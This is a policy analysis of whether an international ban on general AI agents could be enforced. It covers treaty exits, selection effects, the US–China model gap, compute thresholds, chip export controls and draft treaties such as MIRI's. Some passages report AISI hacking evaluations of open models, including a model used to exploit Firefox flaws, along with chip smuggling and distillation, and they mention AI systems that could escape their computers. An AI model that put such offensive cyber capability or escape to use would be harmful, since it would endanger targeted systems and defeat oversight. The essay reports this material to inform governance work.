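When one state leaves an international organisation, others seldom follow, but they are more likely to if that state is powerful. In 1995 the United States announced that it would leave the UN Industrial Development Organization, taking away a quarter of the budget. The organisation cut staff and reformed, Britain and Germany decided to stay, and Denmark promised extra money. Britain then left in 2012, and eight countries followed over the next five years, including France and Denmark, though the organisation survived.

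In a 2024 study of 532 organisations from 1909 to 2014, von Borzyskowski and Vabulas tested whether a member's exit makes an organisation more likely to die. Excluding mergers and replacements, 136 died. An ordinary member's exit had no clear effect, but a founding member's exit made an organisation about five times as likely to die the following year. However, the sample contains only 74 such exits, and fewer than 1 per cent of organisations die in a typical year, so the estimate probably rests on about three deaths. In some of these cases, such as the Warsaw Pact, the founders left because the organisation was already collapsing.

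The same study reports that organisations are less likely to die after an economically powerful member leaves, perhaps because the remaining members unite or carry out reforms. It estimates the risk of death in the following year at practically zero, a result that usually occurs when a sample contains no deaths in those years. With 100 exits by powerful states and a normal death rate of 0.7 per cent a year, one would expect fewer than one death anyway, so finding none is weak evidence that exits make organisations safer. The longer record is more informative. Powerful members left 51 organisations, of which five eventually died. The United States left twelve between 1919 and 2011, and none of them died.

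Results on group departures are fragile too. An earlier version of the study, *When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?*, found that an organization's risk of death rose with the share of members leaving, but the published version found no clear effect.

An AI ban might likewise keep its headquarters and inspectors after the United States or China left, but it would no longer bind a leading AI developer.

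### Whether treaties change what states do

Governments choose which treaties to join, which makes it hard to measure a treaty's effect. Suppose 80 countries have no interest in a weapon and join a treaty against it, while 20 others want to keep the option and stay out. If ten of those 20 build the weapon and no members do, the treaty looks completely effective even though it hasn't changed any country's decision. Researchers call this a *selection effect*. Downs and colleagues doubt easy treaties because of the same problem.

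The Nonproliferation Treaty may look effective partly because states that wanted nuclear weapons stayed out. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and all three built them. In a 2016 analysis, the political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to allow for states' existing preferences and still found that members were less likely to pursue nuclear weapons. This is better evidence than a simple comparison of members and outsiders, but no statistical adjustment can fully capture a government's private intentions.

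Compliance rates from voluntary treaties would make a ban imposed by one state look safer than it was. The governments most interested in general agents could stay out of a voluntary treaty, but an enforcer would compel them to join the ban, so its members would include more states that wanted to cheat.

Researchers can also mistake waiting for compliance. If they stopped collecting data in year 10 of the worked example, they would record the waiting state as fully compliant and might credit the treaty with restraining it.

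### What the odds would be for an AI ban

About four in five of the organisations in Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's count lasted at least twenty years. Of the surviving organisations Gray studied, nearly three in five were doing what their members had founded them to do. If both figures applied to a new AI organisation, it would have slightly less than an even chance of still doing what its members founded it to do after twenty years. This is only a rough guide, since Gray studied trade bodies and the two samples cover different periods.

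The standard is also too lenient for judging an AI ban. A trade organisation counts as alive if its members trade as much as expected, even if some of them break the rules. An AI ban might fail because of one violation, even if its inspectorate was fully staffed and every member had paid its dues.

Few organisations in these samples try to stop their own members from having something that could decide a war. Many deal with things like coffee prices, railways or river navigation. The Wassenaar Arrangement, which is in Debre and Dijkstra's sample, has 42 members and a staff of 13. It coordinates controls on exports of arms and of technology with military uses, but it does not forbid its members to own them. The treaties most like an AI ban do not count as organisations. The Nonproliferation Treaty has no secretariat of its own, and New START had only two parties.

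## Measurements: how fast an AI lead erodes

The worked example of a waiting state assumed that an enforcer's chance of stopping a breakout halves every three years. Nobody has measured that rate, but researchers do measure how far American AI models are ahead of Chinese ones, how soon anyone can download a model as good as the best, and how quickly the computation needed for a given ability falls. Nearly all of these figures concern general-purpose models, so they are better evidence of how fast the forbidden technology would spread than of how long an enforcer's tools would stay ahead.

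### The gap between American and Chinese models

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines results from many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. For each day since 2023, it took the best Chinese model and counted back to the last date when the leading American model had scored no higher. Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months up to December 2025. The gap ranged from four months to 14, peaking in May 2024, just as a Chinese model first overtook OpenAI's GPT-4.

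The US government's testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), got a similar result with different tests. CAISI (2026) estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro, the most capable Chinese model it had tested by April 2026, was about eight months behind the best American models. The developer's own figures implied a gap of only about two months.

Most of that disagreement came from the choice of tests. On a public science test, DeepSeek's model scored 90 per cent and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 96. On a private test of rewriting software in another programming language, DeepSeek's model scored 44 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 78. Developers can tune a model to public tests, deliberately or not, but not to private questions they have never seen. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, finds that public tests understate the gap between freely downloadable models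 and the best closed ones by almost a factor of two. It adds that private tests may overstate the gap, because testers often run Chinese models through outside providers that can make them perform worse.

News reports often give the gap as a percentage of the score, which makes it look small. ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports a 6 per cent gap from Bloomberg Intelligence, which had measured an average of 10 to 15 per cent over the previous year. Stanford's AI Index put the gap at 2.7 per cent, according to Caixin Global's *US and China reach near parity in AI model performance* (2026). In October the state-run China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) gave about 3 per cent.

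A small percentage gap in scores can still represent a long delay. According to Epoch AI, the best score on its index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. A model 8 points below a leader that scores 159 is only 5 per cent behind, but at that pace it would need about seven months to reach the leader's present score.

The American lead, measured in months, has fluctuated since 2023 but has not clearly disappeared. It has lasted because American companies kept advancing. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, estimates that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries stopped but did not enforce the halt elsewhere, the next developer would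 probably need a couple of years to catch up.

An enforcer that obeyed its own ban would stop building general agents, so it could not keep a lead in them by developing them faster than its rivals. It could keep improving its narrow tools, and a rival that improved its own at the same speed would never catch up. That lead might last much longer than seven months, even if it never grew.

### Open models and cheap hardware

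Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, so that anyone can download and run the model. Nearly all the leading Chinese models are open in this way, while the best American ones are closed. The gap between open and closed models matters for a ban because nobody can recall a model once others have copied it.

Epoch AI found that, in the first five months of 2026, the best open models were on average four months behind the best closed ones. Its rule was generous to open models, counting one as having caught up if there was at least a 5 per cent chance that it was the better of the two. When Epoch required open models to score higher, the lag was six months. An earlier Epoch analysis estimated a lag of about three months between January 2023 and October 2025. The true gap is probably wider than these estimates, because companies do not always release their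 best closed models.

Models small enough to run on consumer graphics cards also catch up with the best models in the world within a year or less, according to an August 2025 finding listed on Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page. Training a model takes far more computation than running one, so an enforcer watching large data centres might stop a country from training a general agent but still have no way to find people running a stolen copy.

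Small models would improve more slowly under a ban, because developers often train them on a larger model's answers and would have no new large models to use. Models published before the ban would still be available, and engineers could keep modifying them.

### Hacking ability

An enforcer might stop hidden projects by hacking their computers, so hacking tests are a closer measure of its tools than general scores. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK government's AI Security Institute in July 2026, found that recent open models performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The lag had been six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

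AISI tested GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, in two ways. On 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting a flaw in a program, it did as well as the best models from four months earlier. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it was nearly seven months behind. AISI treats the second result as weaker evidence because it ran fewer tests of this kind. AISI also did not try to get the best possible performance out of the open models, so its results may slightly overstate the lag.

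A single impressive release can make the gap look smaller than it is. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which beat the leading American models in a test of building websites. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) noted that American officials had until then taken comfort in estimates of a six-to-12-month lead. A week later, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported that Kimi K3 reached step 17 of a simulated network attack on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. In a separate test with 41 software flaws, Kimi K3 never gained full control of the target, whereas the best models did so in about half the cases.

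However, Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts, and more models soon followed. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai delayed publishing the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks in August because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws. By October, Epoch AI placed GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the best closed models at hacking. Epoch AI also used the model to attack the Firefox browser through flaws whose fixes were public but had not yet reached users, at a cost of roughly $1,000 per working attack.

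The lead in hacking is also around half a year. An enforcer that depended on hacking tools would have to keep replacing them, because its rivals would have roughly equivalent ones about six months later.

### How long a computing limit would last

Scher and colleagues would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. They set the limit low because nobody knows how much computation would produce a dangerous model. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP and would have been illegal under this proposal.

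Suppose that the computation needed for a given ability falls to a third every year, which is the rate the draft assumes from research published in 2024. A model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP now would take 10²⁴/3ᵗ after *t* years. That reaches 10²² when 3ᵗ = 100, so

*t* = ln 100 / ln 3 ≈ 4.2 years.

If the requirement fell by 90% every year, then after two years anyone could legally train a model as good as the best that needs approval now, without telling the inspectors.

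Such a model might be harmless, since the best models already take far more than 10²⁴ FLOP. The important quantity is the computation a general agent needs when the ban begins. The table also covers a starting point of 10²⁷ FLOP, Aguirre's proposed cap, and includes the 2.5-fold yearly fall he cites for image recognition.

| Yearly fall in computation needed | From 10²⁴ to 10²² FLOP | From 10²⁷ to 10²⁴ FLOP | From 10²⁷ to 10²² FLOP |
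|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 5.0 years | 7.5 years | 12.6 years |
| Threefold | 4.2 years | 6.3 years | 10.5 years |
| Tenfold | 2.0 years | 3.0 years | 5.0 years |

In the middle row, a system that needs 10²⁷ FLOP today would fall below the monitoring threshold after ten and a half years, about halfway through the couple of decades Tegmark hopes for.

A cheat could start a run before it became legal, as soon as it was easy to hide. The draft would let people keep up to 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or their equivalent, outside monitored buildings, where nobody would inspect them. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second. At 40 per cent of that speed, 16 of them would need about five years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, which is too slow to be useful. After a year and a half of threefold annual progress, they could get the same result in less than a year.

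Epoch AI's estimates for individual models allow a rough check of the threefold rate. GPT-4, released in March 2023, took about 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train and scored 126 on Epoch's index. Two years later, Google's Gemma 3 27B scored 131 with about 2.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That is a ninefold reduction in compute over two years, or threefold a year, for a slightly better score.

Other pairs of models give very different rates. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 150 with 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and less than six months later, in January 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 scored 148 with 5.8 × 10²⁴. Taken literally, these figures imply that the computation needed for a similar score falls more than a hundredfold a year, which is hard to believe. Epoch labels its figure for GPT-5 speculative, and Kimi K2.5 may have been unusually well suited to public tests. xAI's Grok 4 may have used about eight times as much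 computation as GPT-5, yet it scored slightly lower.

The trend also can't continue indefinitely. If the compute needed to train a given model kept falling threefold a year, a model that now takes 10²⁷ FLOP would take about 3 × 10¹⁷ after 20 years, which a single H100 could do in roughly 12 minutes. Nobody knows whether the trend will slow before or after general agents become easy to hide.

### Why sudden advances are worse

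Governments can prepare for a steady fall in the computation needed. If it fell by two-thirds every year, they could write the same yearly cut into the treaty's limits. Inspectors would know years ahead how many smaller sites they would have to watch, and the enforcer would have time to arrange an alternative.

A new training method could, with little warning, cut the computing needed to train a general agent tenfold. That would weaken a computing limit as much as 2.1 years of steady progress. Clusters that had been too small to train such an agent would suddenly be large enough, and members would still have to negotiate a lower limit. They might not know they needed one, because whoever discovered the method would have a good reason to keep it secret.

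In September 2024 OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The best score on Epoch's index has since risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models that do not reason this way. Part of a reasoning model's ability comes from the computation it uses while answering, which a limit on training does not cover. A treaty drafted in the summer of 2024 could have been badly out of date within months.

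Jumps can also favour the enforcer. In April 2026 two closed American models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, produced some of the largest gains in hacking ability that AISI had recorded. AISI warns that its measured lag of four to seven months does not predict how soon open models will match them. A similar advance in the enforcer's narrow tools would increase its lead, but the enforcer could not count on making one, and its rivals might make the next advance instead.

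### American chip controls since 2022

The United States has already used a technological lead to try to restrict a rival's AI. In October 2022 it barred sales to China of the most advanced AI chips, nearly all of which Nvidia designs, and of much of the equipment for making them. Nvidia then designed slower chips for the Chinese market, and the United States restricted some of those too.

American policy has since changed direction several times. In April 2025 the government blocked sales of the H20, one of the slower chips, and that summer it allowed them again. In December 2025 President Trump said he would permit sales of the much faster H200. *Jensen Huang is back* (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026) reports that by late 2026 Nvidia had stopped shipping H200s to China despite holding some export licences.

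In June 2026 the Commerce Department applied export controls to AI models for the first time, telling Anthropic to deny all foreigners access to its two most capable models. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality fast enough, so it withdrew the models for everyone. The department later reversed its decision. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) point out in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* that Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the next day, advertising that anyone could use it across borders.

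Under the latest rule, which took effect on November 19, 2026, foreign data centres need an American licence to provide significant computing power to Chinese customers. Chinese companies had been getting round the chip ban by renting Nvidia chips in these data centres, mostly elsewhere in Asia.

**Evidence that the controls slowed China.** Kok and colleagues report one analyst's estimate that foreign data centres supplied roughly 30 per cent of the AI computing power available to Chinese companies. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had expected this supply to nearly triple in 2027. Tencent's president said that losing access to these data centres could delay its next generation of AI models and "sets everyone back in China". Alibaba's chief executive said the company might scale back its plans for new data centres.

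Chinese factories cannot quickly fill the gap. SMIC, the leading Chinese chipmaker, was already running at 98 per cent of capacity, and DeepSeek and other buyers faced waits of more than a year for the latest chips. *The great game of squeezing AI compute access has intensified* (Lim, 2026) reports that DeepSeek also began cutting off long conversations and capping daily use for free users. Alibaba does not expect its cloud business to return to its former growth rate until 2028, according to *Chinese AI model development slows as US chip curbs tighten* (EconoTimes, 2026).

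Some forecasters expect the gap between the two countries' models to widen, to as much as nine months according to *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026). That would be only slightly more than the average gap since 2023. The forecasts were made within weeks of the new rule, and the first models trained entirely under it have yet to appear.

Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that the controls backfired. They write that the gap had narrowed after more than three years of restrictions because scarcity had forced Chinese companies to develop cheaper and more efficient methods. On OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many AI models, Chinese open models grew from less than 2 per cent of traffic in late 2024 to about 61 per cent of usage among the top models in 2026. This growth is good evidence that the models are cheap and useful, but weaker evidence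 that they are as capable as the best.

The Chinese government has also urged companies to buy Chinese chips and withheld approval for about 600,000 H200s waiting in Hong Kong, although the H200 is better than any Chinese chip. Nvidia's share of the Chinese market for AI chips had fallen to 55 per cent by 2025. Experts quoted in Deccan Chronicle's *US Chip Curbs Threaten to Derail China's AI Labs* (2026) expect the latest restrictions to strengthen the shift to Chinese chips even as they hurt in the short term. Tao (2026), writing in a Chinese state newspaper, similarly concedes in *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* that the curbs could limit access to advanced computing while speeding up that shift.

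Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), in *No Red Flags*, written for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, estimate that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power ended up in China. Their evidence comes partly from public trade data, in which China records 75 times as much server equipment arriving from Taiwan as Taiwan records sending there. Taiwan lists the country it ships to, while China lists the country where the goods were made, so the gap suggests that the equipment passed through other countries. Ordinary servers, which are legal, account for some of the gap. But the servers that came through Malaysia and Indonesia cost around $400,000 each on average, far too much for ordinary ones.

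If each chip and its cooling use about 1.5 kilowatts, 1.5 gigawatts would power a million chips, enough for more than 60,000 of the 16-chip clusters that Scher and colleagues would leave unmonitored. An AI ban that depended on knowing where the chips are would start with a large number unaccounted for.

Chinese developers may also have copied directly from American models. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the American science adviser Michael Kratsios has accused Moonshot of *distilling* Anthropic's models, which means training its own model on their answers. American companies are now trying to stop distillation, according to The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips*.

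The gap narrowed while the controls were in force, as Graylin and Rosenwasser say, but this doesn't prove that the controls failed, because Chinese companies might have caught up completely without them. The companies could also smuggle chips, rent them abroad and learn from American models, so the narrowing is poor evidence of what a restriction without these loopholes would have done. It is better evidence that such a restriction is hard to achieve, even for a government with a dominant position in the supply chain.

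The substitution argument is stronger over the long run than over a few years. Four years after the first controls, Chinese chipmakers still could not meet domestic demand, so the controls gained time. But they also gave China a reason to build an industry that later American restrictions cannot easily reach. An AI enforcer that used up its lead this way would need another way to sustain its restrictions by the time substitutes arrived.

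Beijing's refusal of the H200s casts some doubt on the idea of rewarding compliant states with the enforcer's best narrow tools. A government that expects to lose access may decide not to depend on the tools, and it would then have little to lose by breaking out of the regime. Washington's reversals over the H20, the H200 and Anthropic's models have made that expectation reasonable. Offers from several suppliers would be easier to trust, since no single government could cancel them all.

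The comparison is limited because the United States wanted to hold China back while American companies advanced, which gave China strong reason to resist. Under a ban that also bound the United States, China might help track down smuggled chips, particularly if it feared general agents itself.

### From general models to an enforcer's tools

An enforcer's lead would be in finding and disrupting hidden projects, which no public test measures. Searching satellite images for a concealed data centre takes different skills from writing software or answering science questions. Even the hacking tests are only a rough guide, because AISI's simulated networks had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, whereas a government hiding a forbidden project would work hard to keep intruders out.

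It is also unclear how many months of lead an enforcer would need. A half-year lead could be decisive if each new generation of tools found flaws that the last one had missed. It could be nearly useless if a rival could find and repair most of its own weaknesses with last year's tools, or if it disconnected its computers from outside networks. So the chance of stopping a project could fall quickly while the lead in months stayed the same, or barely change while the lead shrank.

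Much of the erosion measured since 2023 also depends on companies openly publishing their methods, selling access to their best models and releasing weights that others can build on. An enforcer could keep its detection tools secret so that rivals couldn't distil them. A ban would also stop companies from training the huge models that make small ones better, and Scher and colleagues would restrict research into more efficient training. If such measures slowed the yearly fall in required computation from threefold to 1.5-fold, the requirement would take 11.4 years instead of 4.2 to drop from 10²⁴ to 10²² FLOP.

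Some of the erosion would continue under any ban that allowed narrow tools. Chipmakers would keep improving chips for legal uses, and engineers working on permitted systems would find methods that also worked for forbidden ones. Money and talent might move from general models to narrow tools, so rivals could catch up with the enforcer in those tools faster than they do today.

Secrecy would also make the lead harder to measure. CAISI's and DeepSeek's estimates of the lead differed by six months even for a model that anyone could download and test. An enforcer could not test its rivals' secret tools and would have to estimate its lead from intelligence reports, as American analysts did when they expected the nuclear monopoly to last until 1953.

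## Draft AI agreements: what they would put in place of one state's lead

A lead of about half a year in general models is a weak basis for a treaty, and nobody knows how long an enforcer's own tools would stay ahead. Most people who draft AI agreements assume that no state will be far ahead, so the United States and China will have to restrain each other.

The most detailed draft is by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. It would stop every country from training more capable general models until researchers could do so safely. People could keep using existing models.

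### Two members with a veto

An Executive Council, at first made up of only the United States and China, would run the agreement. The two countries would appoint the head of a technical body that keeps registers of chips, adjusts the detailed limits and coordinates inspections. Other countries would join the agreement and might later join the council, but until they joined the council they would have no vote, even on amendments.

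Scher and colleagues concede that the United States would lose its lead in AI under their draft agreement. They think no agreement would work without both the United States and China, and they want the council to have few members so that it can change the rules quickly.

The two countries could check each other closely. Anyone planning a medium-sized training run, between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, would have to let officials examine the code and data. An American and a Chinese inspector, both present at the site, would then have to approve the run in writing, whichever country it was in. The technical body would pass everything it learned to both governments, and each would keep using its own spies and satellites.

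But the council's rules also protect its two members, China and the United States. Both must agree before inspectors can make a surprise visit to a suspected site, so either could block a visit on its own territory. The same rule seems to apply to a finding that a country has broken the agreement. The formal procedure would therefore work against Brazil or France, but not against the two countries most able to build a general agent.

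The veto could also stop the limits from keeping up with technology. If engineers found a way to train a model with a tenth of the computation, the head of the technical body could lower the legal limit at once. The lower limit would lapse after thirty days unless both governments approved it, so a government that privately wanted a weaker ban could block the change by withholding approval.

A third country that caught up with the first two would presumably want a seat on the council. A seat would give that country a reason to stay in the agreement, but would add another veto.

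### Keeping track of chips and researchers

Within 120 days of the agreement taking effect, each country would have to find every group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025) and put it in a declared building. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies can easily find a data centre with 100,000 such chips and can probably find one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect groups of fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find.

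New chips are easier to track because so few companies make them. Taiwan's TSMC produces around 90 per cent of the most advanced processors, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of a machine needed to produce them. Inspectors would follow each AI chip from the factory to its data centre. The council could also cap yearly production, so that no country could legally stockpile chips and then break the agreement.

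Inspectors would have to tell permitted uses from forbidden ones. Training a model requires much faster connections between chips than running one does, at least with the methods of 2025. A data centre with slow cables could therefore answer users' questions but not train a large model. If inspectors could not be sure what the chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off.

These measures depend on physical access and a supply chain with few producers, not on one state having better AI than the others. The supply chain may not stay that concentrated if China builds up its own chip industry. Declaring data centres would also make them easier for other countries to destroy, which is partly the intention. Soviet officials in 1946 feared that inspectors would find targets for an American attack, whereas under this draft both sides would disclose their targets so that each could stop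 the other.

Counting chips is not enough if each chip can do more every year. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind modern language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to roughly two years of ordinary progress. They would therefore ban research into better ways of training general models, into training spread across many small sites, and into more efficient AI chips. These bans are meant to slow the rate at which enforcement weakens. In the earlier worked example, halving that rate doubled the time before a breakout became worthwhile.

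Research on particular applications, such as self-driving cars or new medicines, would stay legal, and the technical body could let such projects exceed the computing limit. This exemption gives governments a reason to describe ambitious projects as medical research.

Officials would check compliance with the research ban by interviewing scientists, tracking where they work, and placing auditors in some organisations. The number of people to monitor looks manageable. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical, though some 70,000 people attend the main conferences. Governments could also pay researchers to do other work. After the Soviet Union collapsed, an international centre founded in 1994 kept former weapons scientists in peaceful jobs.

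A secret project would need staff, and some of them might share the fear that led to the ban. The draft would give whistleblowers asylum and protect their families. This could work well against a project with hundreds of employees, but it would do little against a handful of loyal researchers using ordinary computers to try an entirely different approach to AI.

AI systems that can do AI research create another gap, because a government could use existing models to look for better methods without training anything. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues judged that existing models could not obviously contribute much to such research. The more of it AI can do, the more closely inspectors will have to watch what data centres run, as well as what they train.

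### Punishing cheats and letting members leave

Punishment would start with diplomacy, trade restrictions, frozen assets and visa bans. If these failed or there was no time for them, a member could take what the draft calls Protective Actions, which include sabotaging a project's computers, seizing its chips and bombing its data centres. The member would need credible evidence but not the council's permission, although the council would review the action afterwards. The member would also have to announce what it was attacking and when it would stop, and it could not use the attack to take territory or change a government.

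Other members would promise not to treat such an attack as an act of aggression. A nuclear power whose data centres had just been bombed might break that promise. The clause could still help if it persuaded a government that a strike on one building was not the start of a wider war.

Any member could leave after giving a year's notice, but it would first have to hand over or disable its large chip clusters and its machines for making advanced chips. The other members could still attack it if it then began a forbidden project. These terms are a response to North Korea's withdrawal from the Nonproliferation Treaty. They would make it harder for a member to build up its capacity legally and then withdraw, but a government that had already decided to break out would be unlikely to send its chips abroad first.

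Scher and colleagues mention stronger measures that they left out of the draft. China and the United States could install switches in each other's data centres that would permanently disable the chips. New chips could be designed to stop working unless several governments kept renewing their licences. Or countries could keep their largest clusters in a third country, which could confiscate them. The switches would work however far the enforcer's other tools had fallen behind, as long as the data centres' owners could not remove them. But a government could also use them as a weapon in an unrelated dispute, and each side might worry that the other would use them first.

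A more drastic measure would be to destroy the world's AI chips and the factories that make them. A country might then need a decade or more to rebuild enough for a breakout. The draft would leave the chips in place because people benefit from existing AI, even though this shortens the breakout time.

Scher and colleagues admit that the agreement may not last as long as the world needs it to. They worry about countries that stay outside it and about secret projects in countries that join. A leader might believe that another state was close to finishing a secret system, and would then have to choose between trusting the inspectors and abandoning the agreement to build one first. The ban could collapse this way even if the secret project did not exist.

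### Mutual sabotage without a treaty

*Superintelligence Strategy* describes a standoff that rests on threats alone. A state that tried to dominate the world with AI would endanger its rivals whether it kept control of the system or lost it, so they would have a reason to sabotage the project. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang consider sabotage fairly easy, so they think the threat already exists. They would make the standoff more stable by placing data centres far from cities, letting rivals see what goes on inside them, and spelling out in advance how each side would escalate.

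Under this arrangement, states would continue to build AI for their economies and armies, and general agents would not be banned. Only an attempt to gain complete dominance would lead to sabotage. The great powers would also work to keep advanced chips away from terrorists and small rogue states.

It is hard to tell when AI development becomes a bid for dominance, because companies improve their models every few months and no single improvement marks the change. A government that struck too early might start a war over a commercial product, but if it waited too long it would face a finished system. Nuclear deterrence is simpler in this respect because it relies on the threat of a response to an attack that everyone would notice. Sabotage has to stop a project before it is finished, when outsiders can see little of its progress.

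Equal rivals may also be unable to stop each other once general agents need so little computation that a state can hide a project across many small data centres, some underground. Mutual sabotage can work without one state leading the others, but only while attack stays ahead of defence.

*Superintelligence Strategy* describes AI systems that could find hidden nuclear submarines or shoot down most incoming missiles. A country with both capabilities could attack its rivals' data centres, or protect its own, without much fear of nuclear retaliation. Some of these systems might be narrow tools that a ban would allow.

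A treaty could draw a clearer line. A training run above 10²⁴ FLOP is easier to recognise than a bid for world dominance, and a state that knew the limit could avoid crossing it by accident. But neither the United States nor China could use the council against the other, so Scher and colleagues' agreement would depend on much the same mutual threat, with clearer rules about when to carry it out.

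### Regulators, local officials and China

*A Narrow Path*, a plan by the campaign group ControlAI, begins with a 20-year halt to the most powerful models. Countries would forbid AI systems that improve other AI systems or can escape from the computers they run on, and would require licences for models above a certain size. National regulators with some independence from politicians would enforce the rules. They could stop training runs, cancel licences and, in extreme cases, close a company and sell its assets. Later phases would build stronger international institutions and a joint research project.

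Regulators in China do not have that kind of independence. They answer to the Communist Party and can be pressured to overlook violations by a company the government favours. Local officials gain from growth and investment, so a city whose best-known employer was an AI laboratory might help it delay an inspection. Local governments in Hebei and Shandong did something similar in the early years of a national clean-air campaign that began in 2013, when they under-reported pollution from their factories and disabled some of the monitors. This changed only when Beijing sent its own inspectors.

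Sceptics who expect China to sign any AI treaty and then evade it can point to such cases, and to the many restricted chips that appear to have reached the country already. But most of this evasion was by companies and provinces, and Beijing wanted them to follow some of the rules they broke. China's civil nuclear industry has a better record. International inspectors work there alongside Chinese agencies that are competent but not independent. An AI treaty could copy that arrangement, with central inspectors who bypass local officials and foreign inspectors who check the central inspectors' work.

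Scher and colleagues expect each country to assume that the other is hiding chips, so they would not rely on voluntary declarations. Beijing could also reasonably doubt that Washington would keep an AI treaty beyond the next election, given that the United States withdrew from the Iran deal.

The Chinese government's own reasons to comply could weaken, which is a bigger problem than local evasion. The threat of losing foreign chips gives China a reason to follow the rules, but that threat will have little force once China can make enough good chips itself. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, who thinks China is "probably many years behind" in building its own supply. If he is right, access to foreign chips would remain valuable to China for some years, although Beijing's reluctance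 to buy H200s suggests that it is already preparing to do without them.

### What each device would change

In the worked example, a state weighed what it would gain from a breakout against the chance of being stopped, what it would lose if stopped, and the value of staying in the regime. Each measure in these proposals affects at least one of these four factors.

| What the device changes | Devices | Main weakness when no state is far ahead |
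|---|---|---|
| Chance of being stopped | Chip registers, inspectors, whistleblowers, limits on research, sabotage by rivals | The strongest members can block inspections, and small sites are hard to find |
| Cost of being stopped | Sanctions, seizure of chips, military strikes | Nuclear powers and large economies can retaliate |
| Value of staying in | Access to chips, chip-making machines and existing AI models | A country that makes its own loses little by leaving |
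| Gain from breaking out | Evidence that general agents are dangerous, a joint project that shares benefits, a legal route to building one later | Governments have to believe the evidence and trust the promise |

With the original numbers, the enforcer needed a 25 per cent chance of stopping a breakout. Members could halve the required chance to 12.5 per cent by raising the loss from being stopped from 300 to 700, by making membership worth 50 instead of nothing, or by cutting the gain from a breakout from 100 to 43. At the rate of decline in the example, any of these changes would keep the state compliant for three more years.

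The drafts focus on raising the chance that a state that cheats will be stopped. Scher and colleagues' agreement has long articles on chips, inspections and research, but does much less to reduce what a state could gain by cheating. This is understandable, because inspectors can count chips, but an agreement can't dictate what a government believes it would gain. But it means that a government that badly wanted a general agent would want it just as much after twenty years in the agreement.

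The draft's main benefit to members is access to technology. Only members could buy AI chips or run large groups of them, and the council could stop non-members from renting chips or using AI models over the internet. Members could buy chips freely, but both council members would have to approve any sale of chipmaking machines. Scher and colleagues fear that a country might join, build a chip industry and then leave. The rule makes sense, but it withholds the benefit an ambitious country would want most.

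### Ever smaller computers to watch

In a 2023 essay, the AI researcher Matthew Barnett objected that an indefinite pause in AI development may need more and more surveillance. If general agents keep getting cheaper to build, governments that begin by watching a few hundred data centres will later have to watch offices, universities and eventually homes.

Scher and colleagues largely accept the premise. They assume that the computing power needed for a given AI capability falls to a third each year, so inspectors who began with clusters of 16 H100s would have to monitor single chips after about two and a half years. Eventually, ordinary home computers would be powerful enough to be dangerous. Scher and colleagues doubt that governments could monitor those, and think it would be wrong to try.

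The draft agreements would restrict research so that the threshold falls more slowly and inspectors never have to enter people's homes. Much of the intrusion would then fall on researchers instead of machines. Members would forbid some kinds of teaching and publication as well as experiments, and officials would follow the careers of scientists who had done nothing wrong. A few thousand specialists would bear most of the burden, which is better than searching everyone's computer. But the research ban would have to succeed almost completely for decades, because a method that leaks cannot be made secret again.

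Scher and colleagues also argue that the alternative is worse. If a company or government built a superintelligence that it could control, perhaps ten people or fewer might hold more power than anyone in history, and nobody could remove them. Registers of chips are a modest threat to freedom by comparison. This argument should persuade somebody who expects such a system soon, but not somebody who thinks general agents will be useful, controllable and widely available, and who therefore doesn't expect such a tyranny.

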